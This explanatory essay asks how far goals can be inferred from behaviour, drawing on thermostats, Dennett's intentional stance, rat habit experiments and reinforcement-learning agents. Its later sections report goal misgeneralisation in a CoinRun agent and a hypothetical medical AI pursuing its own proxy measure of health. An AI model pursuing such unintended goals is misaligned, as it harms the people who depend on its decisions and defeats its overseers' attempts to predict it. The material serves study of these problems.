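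Knowing exactly which type of person we are watching, and how they discount, isn't enough either. Skalse and Abate consider noisy versions of all three types, in environments where every run ends after a limited number of steps. They prove that in almost all of these environments, for any reward, there is another reward that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy for someone who discounts exponentially. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting give the same relative weight to the next step. So we could predict every gym visit the naive person will fail to make and still not know whether someone with the same reward but consistent preferences would go.

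## The thermostat: when a system has a goal at all

Most people would accept that the losing chess player has a goal, even if we can't tell which one from her moves. It is less clear that simpler systems have goals at all. A thermostat turns a boiler on when a room is colder than a set temperature, say 20 °C, and off when it is warmer. We could say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C. We could also explain what it does without mentioning wants, by saying that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch.

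In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) accepts the first description, half in jest, and uses it to explain his interpretationist view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them reliably predicts its behaviour. On this view, a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, although the difference is enormous.

### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do:

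- From the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics.
- From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
- From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs.

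Using the intentional stance, we predict that the thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants. The prediction is correct, but anyone who understands the switch can make it too. The stance is more useful with a chess computer, because it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to the half a dozen or so worth considering. With people, it is often the only practical strategy. Suppose we overhear a woman on the phone asking someone to pick up wine on the way home with the boss. We can predict that a car will pull up within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. To predict this from physics, we would have to track the car through every junction on its route.

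The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could do such calculations easily. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, so perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will react much the same way to all of them. Whether the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we can choose whether to take it.

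A stricter test is the "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. Saying that it wants food therefore unites facts that a mechanical account would leave separate. The thermostat seems to fail this test, because its bending strip alone explains everything it does.

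### Why richer behaviour narrows the interpretations

Even if the thermostat has a goal, we can't easily say what the goal is about. The device has no concept of heat or boilers. Its control unit could regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if we connected it differently. Dennett suggests that we can attribute to it only something like "A is too F, so do K", where the meaning of the letters depends on the wiring.

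Suppose we give the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear to hear their complaints, and enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We also let it buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to reuse the control unit for a tank or a train. Eventually only one interpretation works in practice, though Dennett grants that others always remain possible in principle. He borrows McCarthy's comparison with coded messages, where a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated decodings that both make sense.

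Rich behaviour narrows the interpretations of a system only if we interpret it charitably. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the same behaviour would also fit a thermostat that wanted the house cold and always chose the worst way to make it cold. Dennett excludes this reading because he starts by assuming that a system is rational and attributes to it the desires it ought to have. He also accepts that two interpretations may sometimes predict a person's behaviour equally well, and holds that there is then no further fact about which one is right.

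### Lecterns, stones and the triviality objection

Dennett himself raises the most obvious objection, that his account would make everything an agent, even the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does.

We can make the same point with utility functions. A falling stone maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the path it takes under gravity and 0 to any other, just as an agent maximises a reward for following its own policy.

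The objection matters for *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility. If the tenant whose preferences between three flats form a cycle would pay a small fee for each swap to a flat he prefers, three swaps would leave him in his original flat with less money. A capable agent would avoid such losses, the argument goes, and so would act like a utility maximiser. Some people then conclude that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Rohin Shah rejects this step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). If even a stone maximises some utility function, knowing that an AI system does so gives us no evidence about whether it will pursue goals in any sense that should worry us.

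Dennett replies that taking the intentional stance toward the lectern gives us no predictions we didn't already have. We knew it would stay put and chose a belief and a desire to match. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) similarly requires that a goal let us predict what a system will do in new circumstances.

His example is a pair of programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the *minimax* algorithm, which works through the possible continuations and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each position in a table of moves. They play identically until we reverse the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly because it consults the rules, but the other program keeps making rows of three. Assuming that a program is trying to win therefore predicts what the first program does after the change, but not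 what the second does.

We can predict only some of the thermostat's behaviour from its supposed goal. If someone opens a window, it runs the boiler for longer, as we would expect. But if we replace the boiler with an air conditioner, the thermostat will turn on the cooling whenever the room is too cold. We could predict this from how its bending strip works, but not from the goal.

Shah's requirement still needs a limit on what counts as a goal. Otherwise "follow this table" would count, since it predicts what the second program will do after the rules change. Shah wants to exclude such goals, along with "choose actions that begin with the letter A", while allowing goals like human well-being. He says he doesn't know of a theoretical way to draw this line. We can't draw it by looking for a search process inside the system either, because a program could search all its options for those that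 begin with A. Many people also pursue goals without a fixed goal in their brains that selects their actions.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Someone could extend the second program's table with moves for the reversed rules, and the program would then pass Shah's test. A large enough table can pass any behavioural test.

The philosopher Ned Block made this the basis of a thought experiment in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. A machine compares what a person has typed so far with this list, finds a conversation that begins in the same way, and gives the next line. It could converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, because it only looks things up. A realist about goals can argue in the same way that it has no goals of its own. The machine might argue for a pay rise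 as persistently as any employee, but nothing inside it represents money or works out how to get any.

One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If the person can choose between just 1,000 sentences at each turn, a table covering 20 turns needs 10⁶⁰ entries, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Dennett similarly argues that a real system may need an internal structure many times more complex to handle ten percent more inputs. A brain is compact and fast, yet it handles new situations almost without limit, so it must represent the world efficiently. If a physical system behaves flexibly enough, we can therefore be confident that it isn't using a table, but we still don't know what is inside. Dennett thinks some of the brain's states probably correspond to the beliefs we attribute, but he treats this as a separate hypothesis that might be false.

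This reply is good enough for anyone who studies real animals or machines, but it doesn't answer Block's question about what the machine would have if it existed. Dennett writes that "all there is to being a true believer" is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Block's machine would be predictable in this way, so Dennett's definition commits him to counting it as a true believer. An interpretationist who finds this hard to accept can point to the programmers. One suggestion in the discussion below Shah's post is that some goal must have guided the choice of entries in the table, but that this goal need not be inside the system that uses it. The realist will agree and add that the goal then belongs to the programmers, at which point the two sides no longer disagree about any prediction.

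### Agents and devices

Two groups of researchers have turned the predictive test into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* responds to each situation by a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness. An *agent* usually chooses the best action for some goal, with an unknown rate of error. The observer starts by treating both explanations as equally likely, then updates on what the system does.

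In a simplified version, a thermostat has two actions, "heat" and "off". We watch ten checks, and it selects "heat" in all five made in a cold room and "off" in all five made in a warm one.

- As a device, it has one unknown probability of heating a cold room and another of heating a warm one. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of five correct choices out of five is 1/6 in each case, or 1/36 for both.
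- As an agent that aims for 20 °C, it has a single unknown error rate. If every value is again equally likely, the probability of ten correct choices out of ten is 1/11.

The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36), or about 77%. But this observer considered only one goal. Suppose "as hot as possible" and "as cold as possible" had seemed just as likely as 20 °C. These two goals fit the behaviour very badly, so the 1/11 for the agent explanation would shrink by almost two thirds, and the result would fall to about 52%. Orseau and colleagues say the thermostat is on a knife edge because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

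A test of the method used a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device explanation was much more likely. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation fitted over 900 times better. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even an inefficient route to it was unlikely to be an accident.

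The method gives no special weight to what happens inside the system. Orseau and colleagues use the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By this standard, Block's machine would be an agent too. The result also depends on the observer's list of goals and devices, which Orseau and colleagues accept, calling their definition of agency "relative".

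### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly a system pursues a goal. They consider it goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising that function predicts its actions well. They don't want to count only perfect agents, so for each average utility the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In simple cases these are the Boltzmann-rational policies, with one value of β for each level of competence. The score is how much better the best-fitting policy predicts the system's actions than random guessing does:

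score = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

where π_β is the policy for a given β, n is the number of possible actions, and the logarithms are natural.

Suppose the room is cold at half of the thermostat's checks and warm at the other half. The right choice has a utility of 1 and the wrong choice −1. A thermostat with a faulty sensor chooses correctly 80% of the time, and the policy that fits this best has β = log 2, or about 0.69. Its score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5, which is about 0.19. The same calculation gives these scores for other thermostats:

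| Thermostat | Right choices | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Works perfectly | 100% | 0.69 |
| Has a faulty sensor | 80% | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 |
| Has its wires crossed | 0% | 0.69 |
| Stuck on "heat", room cold at 50% of checks | 50% | 0 |
| Stuck on "heat", room cold at 90% of checks | 90% | 0.37 |

The thermostat with crossed wires scores as highly as the perfect one because a system is as unlikely to be wrong every time by accident as it is to be right every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such systems a negative score instead. Doubling every utility does not change the score, and a system always scores 0 for anything it cannot influence.

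The last two rows show a weakness that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. The stuck thermostat does the same thing in both houses, but in the colder one it appears to be aiming for 20 °C. The score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that occur, so it doesn't meet Shah's requirement about new situations. The researchers suggest that interventions might separate real goals from accidental ones, but leave this for future work.

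If we don't know the goal, we can try every utility function over a chosen set of variables and take the highest score. If those variables include the system's own actions, the triviality objection returns, because the stuck thermostat gets the maximum score for the goal of heating. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving out actions and measuring only their effects. But the score will be too low if we omit a variable that the system pursues, so they advise treating a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

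### How precisely can we state the goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively. Its main example is a mouse that goes to a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Any goal is a list of conditions, and we can always add another condition to get a more specific goal that fits the same behaviour. A tennis player who wins in under an hour may have wanted just to win, or to win in under an hour.

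We could test some of these possibilities by offering the mouse a different cheese, but we could never test them all, and we can't rely on the formal measure to find the right level of detail. In MacDermott and colleagues' own results, a narrower goal scored higher than the one that had produced the behaviour. They calculated the best policies for an agent in a grid with between one and four goal squares. As they added goal squares, the agent's score for the goal they had given it fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be aiming at those alone.

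The measure can't distinguish ends from means either. One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems implies that if a boiler affects people's comfort only through the room's temperature, the thermostat scores at least as highly for temperature as for comfort. The same would be true of a person who adjusted the heating only to keep a guest comfortable.

A different problem arises when systems respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we need to know what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects in turn. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

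Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself. Dennett could accept most of this and reply that the fit is still objective. Once we choose temperature as the variable, the faulty thermostat scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation. But this reply defends only claims that a system is goal-directed towards a particular variable in particular conditions. Neither measure can show whether a system has a goal unless we first specify what the goal might concern. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as rough tools if people state their assumptions. They would prefer to run systems in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goals are.

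### Knowing the goal may not be enough

Shah's requirement assumes that if we know a system's goal, we can predict what it will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that we may be unable to predict this, even if the system pursues a known goal perfectly.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims to make as many patients as possible recover. It has correctly learned that treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so it chooses treatment 1. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had.

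The AI's choice now depends on what it believes about how blood pressure affects recovery. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that both fit everything the AI has observed. According to one, treatment 1 will now cure 80% of patients and treatment 0 will cure 20%. According to the other, treatment 1 will cure 40% and treatment 0 will cure 80%. We can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which beliefs it has, so we can't predict its choice. If it switches to treatment 0, we can't conclude that it had a different goal all along.

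In other cases, past behaviour can still rule out some choices. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for this when the change sets a variable to a known value. Observing the AI in several environments also makes its behaviour easier to predict. But if the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, and nobody can say how, past behaviour can't rule out any choice.

All of this assumes that we know what the AI is trying to achieve. Suppose it has learned to pursue its own measure of health, which indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers. With the original goal, the AI's past behaviour guaranteed that it would consider treatment 1 at most 40 percentage points less effective than treatment 0. With its own measure, that limit rises to 64 points. If we know nothing about how its measure relates to recovery, the limit is 100 points, so we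 have learned nothing from watching it.

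## The rat at the lever: testing for a goal or a habit

Two rats press a lever for food at the same rate. One wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it, so psychologists call its pressing a *goal-directed action*. The other presses out of *habit*. It has pressed so often in this box that the sight of the lever is enough to make it press, whatever comes out. People do both. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of someone turning on a light, either because she wants to read or automatically on entering a dark room. If the switch has been broken for a week and she still flicks it, she is probably acting out of habit.

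For most of the twentieth century, psychologists argued about which description fitted rats in general. Edward Thorndike held in 1911 that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On this view, the food makes the rat press more, but the rat need not know anything about the food. Edward Tolman thought that rats expect particular results and act to get them. Both accounts predict that a hungry rat will keep pressing a lever that delivers food, so watching it press can't show which is right. But knowing an animal's goal should also help us predict what it will do when circumstances change, and an experimenter can change how much the rat wants the food.

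### Outcome devaluation

*Outcome devaluation* makes the food unwanted and then checks whether the rat still works for it. A careful version has five steps:

1. **Train the rat** to press the lever for pellets.
2. **Make the pellets unwanted, with no lever available.** The rat eats some pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After several rounds it refuses them. If it could press the lever during this step, it might connect the sickness with pressing, and even a rat with a habit would then press less.
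3. **Let the rat taste the pellets again**, so that it can find out that it now dislikes them.
4. **Return the lever, but deliver no food.** If pressing produced the unpleasant pellets, a rat with a habit could learn from them to stop. Without food, the rat has only what it learned earlier to go on.
5. **Deliver the pellets again.** If the rat now presses less than rats that still like the pellets, it really does dislike them.

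The experimenter compares these rats with a control group that still likes the food. In one common design, the control rats also get sick, but not after eating the pellets. The comparison is necessary because every rat eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. A goal-directed rat should press less than the control rats from the start of the test, while a rat with a habit should press as much as the controls.

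The third step is easy to overlook. Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that after a single bout of sickness, only rats that had tasted the sucrose again pressed less for it, while the others kept pressing for something they would have disliked. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Eight had the injection immediately afterwards and eight had it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sucrose. In the test without sucrose, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often.

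The first action may still have been goal-directed rather than a habit, because a rat can ignore a devaluation when its estimate of the food is out of date. In another experiment, where all the rats had the injection immediately, those that had tasted the sucrose again performed the first action less than those that had tasted only water.

Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without a second taste, which seems to contradict this. Balleine and colleagues point out that the rats in their earlier experiments had to push open a panel to reach the food, while Rescorla's did not. Pressing was therefore closer to the food in his rats' sequence of actions, and actions close to the food seem to respond to devaluation directly.

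### What longer training does

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the first success with this method in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing and got another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then turned one group against the earned pellets and another against the free ones. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that if the rats pressed because they knew what pressing produced, only an aversion to the earned pellets should reduce pressing. The first group did press less than the second. General sickness or a dislike of the box couldn't explain the difference, because both groups had been sick after eating pellets. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that pressing seemed to be "controlled by knowledge about the relation between the action and the goal".

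However, the rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they earned didn't stop pressing the lever altogether. Dickinson and Adams suspected that the remaining presses were habitual. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of philosophy lecture slides, argues that we should therefore stop asking whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. The distinction applies to the processes that produce actions, and both kinds of process can contribute to the same action. The rats could also have kept pressing because they still liked the pellets a little, a possibility that became important in later work on people.

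Adams (1982) tested whether practice turns an action into a habit. Some rats earned 100 pellets, one for each press, and others earned 500. Some rats in each group were then taught to dislike the pellets. In the test without food, the dislike reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but had little effect in rats that had earned 500. When pressing produced pellets again, all the rats taught to dislike them pressed less, so those with the longer training had learned the dislike even though it had barely affected their pressing in the earlier test.

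As Nelson explains, the rats that earned more pellets had also pressed more, so Adams ran further experiments to separate the two:

- Rats that made about 500 presses for only 100 pellets still responded to devaluation if they had trained over two days, but not if the same training was spread over ten.
- Rats that got 500 pellets but earned only 100 of them, with the rest arriving while the lever was out of reach, ignored devaluation. Rats that earned 100 pellets and got no free ones responded to it.

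Repeating the movement therefore doesn't fully explain the change. Eating the same food many times in the same box seems to contribute, even when the rat does nothing to get it.

The rule connecting presses to pellets also matters. Under a *ratio schedule*, the lever delivers a pellet after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast produces twice as many pellets. Under an *interval schedule*, it delivers a pellet for the first press after a certain time, so pressing faster produces few extra pellets. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) gave rats some initial training and then 60 pellets on one schedule or the other. Rats on ratio schedules responded to devaluation, but rats on interval schedules did not. The difference remained even when the experimenters matched the chance that a press would produce a pellet, or the time between pellets.

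Dickinson proposed in 1985 that what matters is whether the rat still experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much reward it gets. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed less. On an interval schedule the connection is weak from the start. Nelson's experiments support this. Habits appeared as the rats' pressing became stable, and changing the schedule or the size of the reward made rats with long training sensitive to devaluation again.

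Other experiments found no habits even after long training. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained each rat briefly on one action and extensively on another, both for the same reward, and on a third action for a different reward. Devaluation reduced the first two actions equally. Dickinson and colleagues replied that having several actions and rewards keeps the connection between acting and getting food noticeable. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with practice on ratio schedules. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many devaluation studies have failed to produce habits even with extensive training. Knowing that a rat has pressed a lever thousands of times is therefore not enough to predict the result of the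 test.

### Wanting the food and knowing how to get it

In the account Dickinson developed with Balleine, a goal-directed action must meet two conditions. The animal must represent the outcome as something it wants, and its knowledge that the action causes the outcome must control what it does. Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome. To test the causal knowledge, an experimenter can change what the lever does.

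In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. Some rats earned 120 pellets on each lever, and others earned 360 on each. The experimenters then added a sweet solution that arrived every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. Rats with the shorter training cut down on pressing the lever that delayed the solution, whereas rats with the longer training pressed both levers at similar rates.

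A rat that fails these tests may still know what the lever does. Coutureau and Killcross (2003) gave rats enough training to make them ignore devaluation, then temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, part of the frontal brain. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again. Nelson takes this as evidence that habits suppress the knowledge of what an action produces rather than erase it. This matters to a realist about goals because an internal state that could direct the rat towards food may survive even when it has no effect on how much the rat presses. An interpretationist with only the devaluation test would have no reason to say that the rat was pressing to get food.

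### Models, stored values and policies

Reinforcement learning theory describes several ways a rat could choose whether to press a lever. Suppose the effort of pressing is worth −0.1, a press produces a pellet at the next step, and eating the pellet is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the rat should press.

Under *model-based* control, the rat stores what each action leads to and how good each result is, and calculates the value of pressing when needed. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* compares this to a driver who knows that turning left leads to Cedar Street and, separately, how much she wants to be there. Suppose sickness changes the value of eating a pellet from 1 to −1, the change that *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses to simulate devaluation. The rat can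 work out that it would leave the pellet uneaten, which is worth 0, so pressing is now worth −0.1. It stops pressing without having to try the lever again first.

Under *cached-value* control, the rat stores only the result of the calculation, 0.8 for pressing, and adjusts it after each press. The rat got sick when there was no lever to press, so the value is still 0.8 when the test begins, and it presses. No pellets arrive during the test, so the value falls. If each press moved it halfway to −0.1, it would fall to 0.35, then 0.125, then about 0.01, then below zero, and the rat would stop after the fourth press. A rat under the same control that still likes pellets would have the same values, so the experimenter looks for a difference between the groups rather than for rats that stop.

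Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that the brain uses both kinds of control and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate. A model gives useful estimates after little experience, but calculating with it introduces errors. Cached values become reliable only after a lot of experience. This theory would explain why Adams's rats stopped responding to devaluation after long training, but it also has to account for the many experiments in which long training had no such effect.

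A rat could also press without having stored any value. Daniel Bennett, Niv and Angela Langdon have proposed that animals may learn some behaviour directly as a policy. For example, the rat might store a tendency of 2 to press, which makes it press with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. A pellet after a press increases the tendency. The 2 is not an estimate of how much reward pressing will bring. A cached value stops rising once it matches the reward from pressing, but the tendency to press can keep growing as long as pressing brings more reward than doing nothing.

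| Control | What the rat stores | Pressing at the start of the test, after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Results of actions, and how good each result is | Less than control rats |
| Cached-value | How good each action is | Same as control rats |
| Value-free | How strongly it tends to take each action | Same as control rats |

Devaluation can therefore distinguish a model-based rat from the other two, but it can't show whether a habit consists of stored values or only of a policy. The course of learning may help to show which. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared two learning models on nine mice that were learning to collect a reward after a signal. One model learned values and the other adjusted its policy directly, and both had the same number of adjustable settings. The policy model fitted the mice better. But the study compared only one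 model of each type, and the mice were not pressing a lever, so habits at the lever may work differently.

### The difficulty of producing habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) seemed to have produced habits in people in a laboratory. Participants saw abstract pictures on a screen and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos, a corn snack. One group trained for a single session, and another for six sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the foods until they no longer found it appealing. In the test, the group that had trained less pressed less for that food, but the group that had trained more kept pressing as before.

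Sanne de Wit and colleagues then tried to produce habits through practice in five experiments, reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), and failed each time. Two of them closely followed Tricomi's. People responded to the change in the food's value however long they had trained. A later study by Pool and colleagues, run in several laboratories, also found no effect of longer training in its planned analysis. Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment with people lying in a brain scanner, as Tricomi's participants had, because the stress might encourage habits. They got nearly the same result.

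Pool and colleagues sorted people by how much their pressing had changed and found that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted. They suggested that one day of training may already have given people habits, so two more days could add little. Gera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own data.

The same numbers would appear if many people still wanted the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that nobody had to eat what they earned during the test. A participant who was tired of M&Ms could sensibly earn some to eat later, or press because she thought the researchers wanted a high score. Her pressing would look like a habit even though she was pursuing a goal. Average ratings of the food did fall after people had eaten it, but the average could have fallen a long way even if some people's ratings had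 not.

To make devaluation more reliable, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. After training, a message announced a crisis and warned participants that one of the two items, such as gold, would now reduce their earnings. The analysis covered 107 students; 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. As the researchers had predicted, longer training did not significantly change how much participants cut their pressing for the devalued item.

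They had also predicted that everybody would fall into a single, goal-directed group. Instead, the statistical method sorted people into two groups, 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. Most of the 36 had still cut their pressing more for the costly item than for the other. The proportion who adjusted strongly was higher after three days (77%) than after one (56%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one day had already produced strong habits. The researchers suggest that people with more practice found the change in the rules less confusing.

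People's ratings of the two items after the announcement offer a more direct check, because they were given before the test began. Those who still rated the costly item relatively highly tended to adjust their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32. In the earlier snack studies, the change in how pleasant people found the foods also predicted their pressing, with correlations of 0.20 for Pool's data and 0.28 for Gera's, but the drop in their hunger did not. Failed devaluation therefore probably explains some of the apparent habits. But the correlations are weak, and the researchers had not planned these analyses. The real connection could be stronger, since ratings are an imprecise measure of what people want, or other causes could account for most of the differences.

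The new method may fail to detect habits. After an earlier experiment with abstract rewards, de Wit and colleagues worried that telling people about a change in value might encourage them to think about their goals, which could override the effect of repetition. A message about losing money might do the same, leading people to stop themselves from acting on habits they had formed. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that people can suppress habits in this way, and so doubt that this kind of task can measure them. They point to other experiments in which the same people gave the old, practised response when they had to respond almost immediately, and the response that suited their current goal when they had more time.

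### What it is about the food

If devaluation reduces pressing, the pressing depended on the outcome. But the outcome has many features, and the test may not show which the animal wanted. A sucrose pellet tastes sweet and relieves hunger, and a rat that gets sick after eating one may reject everything about it.

How an experimenter devalues the food can narrow this down. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes mice that pressed a lever for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink, while a device held their heads still. Before one test they had 45 minutes to drink the flavour they had earned, and before another they could drink a different flavour. After brief training, the mice pressed less if they had just drunk the earned flavour. They drank similar amounts before both tests, so fullness alone can't explain the difference, and the flavour must have mattered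 to them.

The mice may also have wanted the nourishment. To find out, an experimenter would have to separate the flavour from the nourishment, since the two had always come together in training. Researchers run similar tests on trained programs. For example, the mice could choose between a lever that delivers the familiar flavour in plain water and one that delivers an unflavoured drink with the same nourishment. Even a clear preference for the flavoured water would not settle whether the mice wanted the flavour itself, because a mouse that has always received food with that flavour might choose it as a sign of food, and switch after a few drinks without nourishment.

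## The game agent that ran past the coin

Two possible goals can coincide throughout a program's training, as flavour and nourishment did for the mice. Programs are easier to test, though, because the experimenter can move the target in a video game instead of devaluing it.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to collect a single coin. Touching a monster, lava or any other obstacle ends the run. In the original version, the coin is always at the far right and is the only source of reward.

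In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a game from the picture on the screen, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The 100,000 training levels varied in layout, so the agent had to learn to handle obstacles in general and couldn't memorise a sequence of moves. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

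Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue something other than what it was trained for. An agent that died or got stuck would have shown a failure of capability instead. To make the distinction precise, they use the comparison between agents and devices from the thermostat example. A system misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment but its behaviour still fits the agent explanation better than the device one. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the target's old position came from an agent, and about 7% for a mostly random path. The calculation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun, so there we have to judge the agent's competence by watching it play.

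### How often the agent missed the coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that always moved right and sometimes jumped got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so these figures give little reason to think it was aiming for the coin.

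Langosco and colleagues counted only the runs in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end. They compared the frequency of these runs with how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it less often, so the coin may have had a slight influence on its behaviour.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at collecting moved coins, and higher percentages helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

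### Which goals the tests rule out

At least four goals fit the original agent's behaviour in training: reaching the coin, reaching the end wall, moving right, and scoring points. The last of these makes no prediction until we add a belief about what earns points. Langosco and colleagues also ran a second test, in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The goals predict different behaviour in the two tests:

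| Goal | Coin moved | Agent can pass through the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the wall | Stays at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs to the wall | Runs through the wall |
| Score points, expecting them from the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Score points, expecting them further right | Runs to the wall | Runs through the wall |
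| *What the agent did* | *Usually ran to the wall* | *Ran through the wall* |

In the second test, the agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The best explanation is therefore either that its goal is to keep moving right, or that its goal is to score points and it has a false belief. We can't distinguish these explanations by moving the coin, just as we couldn't separate Romeo's preferences from his beliefs by observing his choice. The next case uses language models to examine whether trained systems ever pursue their score.

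Alternatively, the agent might want the coin but recognise it only beside a wall. The second test counts against this, though such an agent might have kept looking after finding no coin at the wall. It is harder to explain in this way a run that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which the coin was visible behind the agent while it kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

"Keep moving right" resembles the direction reward in the three-cell corridor. In an earlier account of the experiment, Koch, Langosco and colleagues call it an "action space proxy" because it refers to the agent's actions and not to anything in the picture. That makes it almost a description of the policy, but it is still informative, because it correctly predicted what the agent would do at a wall unlike any in training.

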